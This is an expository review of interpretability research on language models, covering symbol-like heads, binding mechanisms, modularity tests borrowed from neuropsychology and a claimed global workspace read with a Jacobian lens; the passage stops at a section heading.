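In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a transformer that contains all three. Their network fills in templates. Its prompt might contain the example "the program was translated by a compiler", followed by "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", it should write "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The task also includes random strings of symbols, where knowing English doesn't help.

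The researchers went from rules to weights in three stages:

1. They wrote the algorithm as production rules in a language called PSL. A rule's condition can only check that certain variables have certain values, and its action can only set values. One set of rules labels each symbol in the prompt with its place in the template, and another uses the labels to write the answer.
2. A compiler translates the rules into instructions for an intermediate machine. This machine has queries, keys and values like a transformer, but they contain symbols instead of numbers.
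3. A second compiler gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, and each possible value its own vector there. It then works out the weight matrices that produce the numerical queries, keys and values.

Each layer of the finished network carries out a production rule. Matching a query against the keys tests the rule's condition, and the value vector performs its action.

A smaller invented example shows how a dot product can test a condition. The prompt contains "a b" with the answer "b a", followed by the question "c d". The rule for the first symbol of the answer is "copy the symbol that is second in its pair and belongs to the current question". Two entries of each key encode the symbol's place in its pair, and two encode which question it belongs to. The query is (0, 1, 0, 1).

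| Symbol | Place in pair | Question | Key | Query · key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| b | 2 | 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| c | 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| d | 2 | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 |

Only "d" meets both parts of the condition, so the head attends to it and copies it. The head would do the same for any other symbol in that position, because the keys don't encode which symbol it is.

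This network was built so that its residual stream acts as a working memory. But unlike an ordinary transformer, it attends to a single position instead of averaging over several, and it has no MLP blocks because the task only requires copying symbols.

Smolensky and colleagues stress that their work concerns "computability, and not learnability". They prove that PSL can express any computable function, so being able to compile an algorithm is no evidence that a trained model uses it. They also describe an earlier attempt by Friedman and colleagues to train transformers restricted to similar discrete operations. Those networks learned simple tasks but struggled with long inputs.

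### An A-B-A pattern in trained models

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in models that nobody had programmed to have them. Their main task used triples of random tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB. The model saw two complete triples and had to finish a third. Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time.

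One of their prompts consists of "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe", so the missing token is "ks". They proposed that three types of attention head produce it:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do in this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers | The last token of each complete triple | Match the second "iac" with the first, and the second "ptest" with the first, and mark both as A |
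| Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers | The end of the prompt | Attend to the two marks and predict that the missing item is also A |
| Retrieval heads, in later layers | The end of the prompt | Find the token that has the role A in the unfinished triple, and copy "ks" |

To test the account, Yang and colleagues paired this prompt with "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks". The second prompt follows the ABB pattern, but its answer is also "ks", and its complete triples end in the same tokens as the first prompt's. If a head's output at those tokens represents only the tokens, copying it from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If the output represents the role, copying it should change the role from A to B and push the model towards "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both prompts.

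The researchers scored each head by how far the copy moved the model in that direction:

s = (score of "ixe" − score of "ks", after the copy) − (the same difference before it).

If "ks" led by 3 before the copy and by 1 afterwards, s would be −1 − (−3) = 2. The score can therefore be positive even if the model's answer stays the same. In Llama-3.1 70B, relatively few heads had scores significantly above zero, and they appeared at the expected positions and in the expected order of layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same pattern but the last two tokens swapped.

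Yang and colleagues found further evidence by removing heads. When they ablated the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result.

They repeated the search in 12 other open models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were almost perfect at the task with ten examples and had significant heads of each type. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads.

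In this task, "A" may mean little more than "the first item". Yang and colleagues suggest that the abstraction heads pick up a token's position within its triple. In a follow-up with four-item patterns, they found that the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads correlated more strongly with position within the example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the role of the previous item (0.33 and 0.29). A position label can still serve as a variable if later heads use it the same way for every token. But the evidence doesn't extend to roles that have no fixed place in the text.

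The three stages also appeared when Llama-3.1 70B solved letter-string and word analogies, though often in different heads. Symbolic induction heads' scores on the triples correlated at 0.42 with their scores on letter strings. Within the word analogies, the correlation between synonym and antonym problems was −0.63. The model seems to reuse a general method more consistently than it reuses particular heads, so these results are weak evidence that a single rule-applying part serves every task.

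The symbolic induction heads are mostly the same heads that earlier researchers found to produce "function vectors", which represent the task a prompt demonstrates (r = 0.86). They overlap little with ordinary induction heads (r = 0.11).

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. The circuit was already working before the models became accurate, and the contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Copying activations from the induction stage worked even when the two prompts had no tokens in common. This is good evidence for something like a rule, since the pattern carried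 over to tokens that were absent from the prompt it came from.

### When training produces an abstract variable

Yang and colleagues considered reliable success on random tokens to be strong evidence of symbol processing in itself. A later study by one of the same researchers gives a reason for caution. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one example per prompt. They then tried to switch the role recorded at the example's third token. If z is the activation there, and e_A and e_B are its averages over ABA and ABB prompts, the change for an ABA prompt is

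z → z − e_A + e_B.

This replaces the average effect of the role and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The "flip rate" is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer for the other pattern.

Networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens reached 95% accuracy on new prompts with a flip rate of only 5%, so they could complete the pattern without relying on an abstract role at that position. With 500 tokens or more, the flip rate was close to 100%. With the vocabulary still at 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate to 95%. Much longer training also sharply raised the flip rate in networks with small vocabularies.

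Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which each token appeared only as A or only as B. The networks still got almost every familiar kind of prompt right, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. The networks with the small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles, as expected if they had learned which tokens go where instead of the pattern.

These results partly answer the question the compiled network left open. Transformers can learn an abstract variable through training, and do so more readily when shortcuts based on particular tokens stop working. But the small transformers developed only the symbol abstraction heads. Instead of developing the other two types, they kept the two query tokens in separate subspaces and rotated them according to the pattern so that the right one ended up in the position that determines the output. Li and Webb suspect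 that producing the missing heads might require a greater variety of rules.

A network can reach a high flip rate without attention. A plain multilayer perceptron, which receives all the tokens at once, reached 100% in all five runs. A high flip rate therefore shows that a network uses an abstract role, but not that it has the mechanism found in Llama. Researchers do not yet know how the perceptron applies the rule.

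### Binding by looking back

The retrieval stage in Yang and colleagues' account assumes that the model has already bound the role A to "ks". Binding also distinguishes "Laura is a physicist, Greg is a nurse" from the same sentence with the jobs swapped. A list of the concepts active in a network, such as the J-lens gives, would be the same for both sentences. *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, by Leshinskaya, Webb and colleagues, summarizes earlier work by Jiahai Feng, who found that language models mark Laura and her job with one abstract vector, and Greg and his job with another. Feng called these vectors binding IDs.

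Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses such labels to answer a question. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers proposed that the model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance, and then looks back at the story twice:

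1. At the word "coffee", the model stores the labels "second character" and "second object", together with "second drink".
2. At the end of the question, it has copies of the labels for Carla and the cup. Attention matches them with the labels stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
3. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and copies it into the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. One copy of a label is a pointer, the other is an address, and the information stored beside the address is the payload. The method would suit a model that has to process a story before it receives the question.

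The main test separates the pointer from the word it points to. The researchers wrote a second story that reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so that the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied activations from the end of that prompt into the original one. In Llama-3-70B, copying from any layer after 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was the wrong answer to the original question and did not appear in the second story. The copied activations must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original text.

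The same pattern appeared when the story added that one character could see what the other was doing. Between layers 24 and 31, changing only the sentence about seeing had no effect, nor did changing only the question and answer, but changing both made the model treat the character as informed. A pointer and an address would behave like this, because they work only if they match.

Prakash and colleagues found similar results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. They used only questions that the models answered correctly. All the stories had two characters, so the experiments did not test how the mechanism works on longer lists.

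### Where binding fails

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 bound groups. They began with the established view that models retrieve an item by its position, and compared it with two alternatives. A short example shows how they told the three apart. The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The other prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. Each account predicts a different result:

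| Mechanism | What the activation carries | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The name Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

A transformer may need the reflexive mechanism because tokens can't attend to later tokens. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't yet reached "tea", so it can't store "tea" at that position to help answer "Who loves tea?" To check that the activation carried a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied it from a prompt whose answer was a food that didn't occur in the original prompt. The model didn't name that food when they copied the activation before retrieval, but did when they copied it one layer later.

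With 20 groups, position determined the answer mainly near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers after such a copy. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, so the model seemed to track position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and partly compensated for this. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

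The researchers then combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p and is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. The other weights also depend on the group. The formula's predictions for Gemma-2 2B scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means they match the model's probabilities exactly. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 scored by giving every group the same probability. Keeping all three mechanisms but making the position exact lowered the score to 0.85, so the bell curve is needed to explain the model's behaviour.

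Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made the position less precise. With 10,000 tokens of padding, information about position had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Training can change how much a model relies on position or content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same kind of test to lists of up to eight objects. A model trained only on text relied mostly on position, while one also trained on images mostly matched the content of the query, which should still work as lists grow. *Seeing to Generalize* calls this content matching "symbolic", but Yang and colleagues use that word for representations that stay the same when the content changes, so the two findings support different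 claims.

### The dispute over approximate symbols

In a classical program, a variable works equally well whatever its value and wherever the value is stored. The mechanisms in language models do not meet that standard. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still contained some information about the particular tokens, and they wrote in an earlier version of the paper that the model probably implements "an approximate version" of the three stages. In the symposium summary by Leshinskaya and colleagues, Idan Blank reports that even heads devoted to one grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object, also respond to whether the sentence is plausible.

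The heads may also fail to represent some relations. In the same summary, Gustaw Opiełka and Claire Stevenson report heads that encode relations such as "opposite" but not "successor" or "predecessor". This seems to conflict with the letter-string results, where Yang and colleagues found the three stages in problems about exactly those two relations. The conflict may arise partly because the heads handle the roles while knowledge of the alphabet is elsewhere in the model. In the letter-string problems, the effects in the MLP blocks came mainly after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves a letter and then uses MLP blocks to find the next or previous one.

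Sceptics can argue that these mechanisms only resemble symbol processing, but defenders reply that a system can implement a rule imperfectly. People also reason better about some subjects than others, and few psychologists would conclude that they never follow rules. Even ACT-R selects its rules partly through numerical processes. An activation can also carry a clean variable alongside other information. A linear probe trained on the outputs of Yang and colleagues' abstraction heads identified the role correctly 98.6% of the time for tokens it had never seen. The probe shows only that the information is present, not whether the network uses it. But Li and Webb found that, in networks trained on varied data, changing the average effect of the role while leaving the token-specific part in place reversed nearly every answer.

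The reply is convincing when departures from the rule look like noise. For example, Yang and colleagues found that the abstract role was less distinct in the heads' outputs when the model answered wrongly, as one would expect if a rule sometimes fails. The reply is less convincing when a different description predicts the errors. In a story with two drinks, the description "the model follows a pointer to the second one" is accurate, and it correctly predicted an answer that neither prompt would have produced. But for the tenth of 20 items, an exact pointer predicts the model's behaviour badly, while the blurred position combined with the two other mechanisms predicts it well.

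## Mental faculties as separable parts of a network

Psychologists also divide the mind by subject, into faculties such as language, arithmetic and understanding other people, whereas a rule or a pointer can serve a task on any subject. Evidence from brain damage gives this division some support, because people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic or work out what someone else believes. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argued that a model would need a similar division to use language well in real life, whether engineers built it in or training produced it.

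Psychologists call a separable part of the mind a module. It serves one kind of task, and damage to it has little effect on other tasks. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, notes that Jerry Fodor also requires modules to be innate, hard-wired and closed to most information from elsewhere, while Max Coltheart requires none of these properties. A language model acquires its organisation in training, so only a looser definition like Coltheart's could apply to it.

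### Three claims about a module

Suppose a network answers both sums and questions about people's feelings, and a researcher says that it has an arithmetic module. The researcher could mean any of three things:

- Selective response: some units are more active during sums than during questions about feelings.
- Dependence: the network needs those units for sums, so disabling them lowers its score.
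- A separate part: the units have their own inputs and outputs. They receive the numbers, work out the total among themselves and pass it on, and the rest of the network uses the total without taking part in the steps.

An architectural description specifies parts and the routes between them, so it needs evidence that the parts are separate. A unit's selective response does not show that a task depends on it, since a unit that detects digits might be active during every sum without influencing the answer. Even the units that sums do depend on may not form a separate part, because they could be scattered through the network, each interacting mainly with units that serve other tasks.

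### Localisers borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists define the brain's language areas by what they do rather than by their exact position. They find these areas in each person with a localiser, a short experiment that compares brain activity in two conditions. In the usual language localiser, people read sentences and strings of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences count as language areas.

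In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models similar material: 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They treated each number in the vector that a layer passes on as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to non-words, and called the top 1% the model's language network.

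They then ablated these units in ten models. Removing only the top 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. With the full 1% removed, five models quoted in the paper could no longer finish "The quick brown fox" sensibly. The localiser therefore found units that respond selectively to language and that the models depend on to process it.

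This method worked less well for other faculties. The localiser for demanding reasoning compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people think and feel, and its localiser compares ten stories about a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph or map. AlKhamissi and colleagues found the expected effects of ablation in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

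*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, had more discouraging results. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the most responsive 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than ablating the least active 1% or any of 15 random selections. On one mathematics test, ablating the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the units from the arithmetic localiser did more damage than ablating those from the theory-of-mind localiser.

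Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the localisers may have failed because they used too few stories and only simple sums. But the result also shows that a strong average response in one part of a network is poor evidence that the network depends on that part.

Even when ablation has the expected effect, the units may serve a wider function than the localiser's name suggests. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ablated theory-of-mind units in 20 models and found evidence that the models also use some of these units for pragmatic reasoning, or working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. If so, the name "theory-of-mind network" reflects how the units were found and is too narrow a description of their role.

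### Double dissociation and Plaut's network

If damage to one group of units impairs arithmetic but not answers to questions about feelings, that is a single dissociation, which is weak evidence for a module. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare it to a knee injury that stops someone from running but not from walking. Both use the knee, but running strains it more.

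Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient with the opposite problem. A patient known as KT could read every regular word and made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but no made-up words. Together the two patients form a double dissociation, which many psychologists took as evidence for two reading modules, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules.

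A weak double dissociation can come from a single shared resource. For example, a mildly injured patient might score 80% on sums and 60% on grammar, while a badly injured one scores 30% and 50%. The two patients have different strengths, but the mildly injured one outscores the other on both tasks, so sums may simply suffer more quickly as damage increases. The pattern is stronger if each patient outscores the other on one task, because a patient with more of a single resource should do at least as well on both.

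In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut argued that a network could show double dissociations without having a module for either task. The argument used a simulation of reading:

1. The network learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words.
2. One group of connections led from spelling towards meaning. Another "cleaned up" a rough meaning by pulling it towards a familiar one.
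3. Concrete words made more use of the clean-up connections because their meanings were richer. Abstract words relied more on the connections from spelling.
4. Removing connections from spelling mainly harmed abstract words, and removing clean-up connections mainly harmed concrete words.
5. Yet both groups of connections took part in reading both kinds of word, so neither was a module for concrete or abstract words.

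As *Commentary on Thomas* points out, standard neuropsychological reasoning would have inferred separate modules for the two kinds of word.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Malharin and colleagues trained ten simpler networks, made ten copies of each and removed random connections between spelling and meaning. Most copies had more trouble with abstract words, but at every level of damage some had more trouble with concrete words. A researcher who picked one copy of each kind would have a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports a similar result in a network with a single mechanism and describes the apparent dissociations as the two tails of a bell curve.

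Bullinaria thinks many such results come from networks that are too small. If a network has few units, one unit can contribute so much to an answer that it acts as a module. In larger networks, where each unit contributes little, Bullinaria found that random damage produced single dissociations instead of double ones, and regular items withstood it better than irregular ones.

Size does not remove Plaut's main objection, because the two groups of connections did have different functions. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call them modules. Whatever they are called, these specialised groups did not correspond to the two categories of word in the experiment. A double dissociation can therefore be good evidence that two tasks rely on different things without showing what those things are. Chater similarly argues that each proposed link between a deficit and a cognitive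 structure needs its own supporting evidence.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest search so far for human-like modules in language models. The search used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a separate network in the human brain. The six models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters.

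Instead of a localiser, the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron affects the answer. Every problem had an alternative version with a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The score for neuron i was

(zᵢ − zᵢ′) × gᵢ,

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are its activations on the original and the alternative, and gᵢ is the rate at which the model's preference between the two answers changes with that activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on one version and 0.5 on the other, and gᵢ is 0.4, its score is 0.6. A neuron that responds very differently to the two versions but has no effect on the answer scores zero, so this method avoids one weakness of localisers.

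For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all problems and kept the top 0.1% of neurons in the MLP blocks, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

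In a model with two million neurons, with 2,000 selected for each task, these percentages mean that two tasks share about 457 neurons if they belong to the same domain and 117 if they do not. Two random selections would share about two. So tasks in the same domain mostly use different neurons, and tasks in different domains share many more than expected by chance.

The researchers also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. The groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because the researchers fixed the number of groups at four, this result supports the boundaries between the domains but does not show that the models have exactly four faculties.

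To test dependence, Han and colleagues took the neurons selected for one task and changed their activations during another. The new values came from the alternative version of the problem being tested. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. Averaging the results model by model gives slightly different figures, 23.5 and 2.7. The effect varied by domain:

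| Neurons selected for | Points lost on other tasks in the same domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

These losses overstate how much the models depend on the neurons. The replacement values carry information about the wrong answer, so the intervention adds misleading information as well as removing useful information. When the researchers instead replaced the activations with their averages in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy in the same domain fell by 6.2 points for language, 8.0 for formal reasoning and about 2 for physical and social reasoning. Accuracy in other domains fell even less, so the selected neurons still mattered most in their own domain, but the model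 could usually do without them.

### How well the controls answer Plaut

Han and colleagues did not ablate random neurons, but the neurons for tasks in other domains serve as a control. Each task contributed the same number of neurons in a given model, and ablating those from other domains did little harm. This is arguably a stricter comparison than random neurons, because the control neurons matter for other tasks. The averages also cover up to 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks and six models, so the pattern is very unlikely to consist of a few chance extremes like those in Malharin and colleagues' networks.

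Differences in difficulty are also an unlikely explanation. Average accuracy before ablation was similar in every domain, from 81% to 85%. More importantly, ablating language neurons harms language tasks more than ablating formal-reasoning neurons does, while the reverse is true for formal-reasoning tasks. No single resource could produce both results if losing more of it always made performance worse.

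The researchers always tested a task's neurons on other tasks, so the effect could not have come merely from fitting the problems used to select the neurons. But tasks in the same domain may resemble one another in ways unrelated to reasoning, since physical problems mention objects and materials and social problems mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by how similar their wording was. The best of four similarity measures reached an index of 0.39, half the figure for neurons, and tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers adjusted for each measure. Shared vocabulary might explain some of the grouping but probably not all of it.

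They did not control for the form of the answer in the same way. They selected neurons at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, where some neurons may only help the model choose between numbers or between verb forms. Most arithmetic tasks have a number as their answer, and most language tasks require the right form of a word. A shared answer format could therefore explain some of the overlap, but not all of it, because formal reasoning also includes logic problems with yes-or-no answers and code that prints words.

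Han and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. The method separated the neurons for language from the rest, but it did not separate those for the three kinds of reasoning from one another. They take this as evidence that the modules depend on the model's ability to solve the problems. But GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so it may have had few neurons that distinguished the answers, regardless of what such neurons do in a larger model. A better test would be to use social, physical and arithmetic questions that all require the same pair of answers.

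The study answers the objections about chance, small networks and difficulty quite well, but it only partly answers Plaut's main objection. The neurons for two domains clearly differ in function, yet the difference might partly come from the kind of answer, or from some other property that the tasks in a domain share, just as the difference between concrete and abstract words came from the richness of their meanings.

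The comparison with the brain also needs care. Han and colleagues suggest that modules may be a general feature of intelligent systems, because separate neurons prevent interference between different computations and between different skills as they are learned. Language models use no extra energy when more of their neurons are active, so saving energy can't be the reason they have modules. But these models learned from human writing, so any similarity to the brain did not arise as independently as wings did in unrelated species. For many of the 46 tasks, no one has measured brain activity, and the researchers describe their assignment of tasks to brain networks as well-motivated hypotheses.

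### Functions found by grouping features

Researchers who start with human faculties may miss divisions that people would not think to look for. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, instead started with features that sparse autoencoders had found in three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They grouped features that responded to the same tasks into "parcels". They then gave the parcels descriptions such as "Country Identification" and "Legal-Moral Evaluation", and linked them to broader capabilities such as verification and causal reasoning.

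Most of the tests used the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. On new examples, descriptions of parcels predicted what would activate them better than descriptions of random groups or single neurons did. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. These comparisons support the idea that parcels respond selectively and that particular functions depend on them, though these functions are narrower than a whole faculty such as language.

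The map has 270 parcels because 270 had the best combined score of the numbers tried, which ranged from 10 to 300. The score included how good the descriptions were and how little they repeated one another, so it partly measures how easy the map is to read. Four domains and 270 parcels could both be useful divisions of the same network, but we can't infer from either number how many parts the network has.

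Sun and colleagues also arrange the capabilities in four levels, from perception to application. To support this, they trained small models on both retrieval and two-step reasoning. These models reasoned better than others trained on reasoning alone with the same number of examples. This shows that training on one skill helps a network learn another, but that could happen without a matching hierarchy of parts inside the network.

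### Inputs and outputs

Identifying a part's neurons or parcels does not show what information it receives or passes on. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the middle and later layers, while only language neurons were common in the early layers. They suggest that the model first analyses the language of a problem and then passes the result to the reasoning systems. The neurons' positions are consistent with this, but the researchers did not trace or interrupt the flow of information, and they leave the question to future work.

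The two main studies also differ on whether reasoning needs the language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units cannot understand the input, and so fails at any task posed in words. Han and colleagues found that changing language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. The two groups probably mean different things by "language". A model may need the units that respond more to sentences than to nonsense in order to read a question, whereas the neurons that distinguish "is" from "are" just before the answer can change without affecting its reasoning.

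It is also unclear whether language is a single part. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) found units that support grammar across 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, and different types of agreement used the same units. But *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models and found little overlap, even among tasks concerning the form of language. Still, a circuit for one of these form tasks could perform another form task better than a circuit for reasoning or factual recall could. Two circuits may therefore do similar work with different components, and counting shared neurons would not reveal this similarity.

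Looking only at neurons could also hide modules. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) searched small networks trained on several tasks for groups of directions whose removal harmed one task but not another, and found modules that were not visible in single units. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons or directions make better components, and being able to choose any direction gives them more freedom to find the division they are looking for.

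Sun and colleagues come closest to describing routes. They estimated connections between parcels in different layers and measured which parcels became active together. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, for example, the link between a parcel for checking truth and one for detecting affirmation was stronger when the model answered truthfully. They acknowledge that such links alone do not show that one parcel influences another. Their interventions changed the parcels' activity but did not block connections between them.

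According to *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024), the case for a language network in the human brain includes evidence that its areas are strongly interconnected, as well as selective for language and necessary for it. No study of language models has yet made a comparable case for a mental faculty.

There is good evidence that some units respond selectively to language and that models depend on them. Han and colleagues extend the claim of dependence to formal and physical reasoning, though the models can often do the tasks without the selected neurons, and the result for social reasoning is less certain. The boundaries between domains are also gradual. When Han and colleagues changed the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1%, accuracy fell by 43.0 points in the same domain and by 16.6 points in the others.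 None of these results establishes a separate part with its own inputs and outputs. Global workspace theory, for one, assumes such parts when it describes specialised processes that exchange information through a shared store.

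## Working memory and the claim of a global workspace

Global workspace theory describes the mind as many specialised processes that work separately and exchange information through one small shared store. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988 to explain why people can talk and reason about only a fraction of what their brains are doing. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that training had produced something similar in several of Anthropic's Claude models, although nobody had designed it.

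The claim concerns what philosophers call access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether a system with such access also has experiences.

### Four requirements

In Soar and the Common Model, working memory is a limited store that the other parts of the system use. Global workspace theory adds requirements about how items enter the store and which processes receive them. Anthropic invited three responses to the paper and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of them, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, list four conditions:

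- Modules: several specialised subsystems do sophisticated work in parallel.
- Bottleneck: these subsystems share a workspace with limited capacity, so only some information can get in.
- Global broadcast: every module receives whatever is in the workspace.
- Selection: the current contents influence what enters next, which lets the workspace coordinate the modules through a complex task.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote another of the responses, helped develop a version of the theory for the brain. In their version, neurons with long-range connections keep one item active and share it across the cortex. An item enters this workspace abruptly, in a process they call ignition. A stimulus too weak to notice causes a brief local response, while one that crosses the threshold sets off widespread, sustained activity after about 250 milliseconds.

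Every layer of a transformer has access to the residual stream, whatever the weights are. But the stream carries everything the network passes from layer to layer, so it doesn't select anything. Anyone who claims that training has produced a workspace therefore has to identify a part of the stream's contents that the network treats differently from the rest.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The usual evidence that a person is conscious of something is that they can put it into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later.

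A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. Let h(ℓ, t) be the stream at layer ℓ and token position t. For each layer, the researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

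The averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from an effect that depends on one context. Suppose a small step in direction A raises the score for "spider" by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 in three contexts, while a step in direction B changes it by 1.2, −0.7 and −0.5. The lens associates A with "spider" because A's average effect is 0.4, while B's is zero despite its large effect in the first context.

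To read an activation h, the lens skips the remaining layers and uses the average table instead:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h)).

The model uses the matrix W to turn a final vector into token scores, and norm is a rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of W J(ℓ) is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction in the residual stream. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ). It gives similar readings in late layers but mostly noise in earlier ones.

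A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so combinations of J-lens vectors may be able to produce any activation. The researchers therefore restrict the J-space to points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, and the remainder is what is left over. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain.

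### Replacing a spider with an ant

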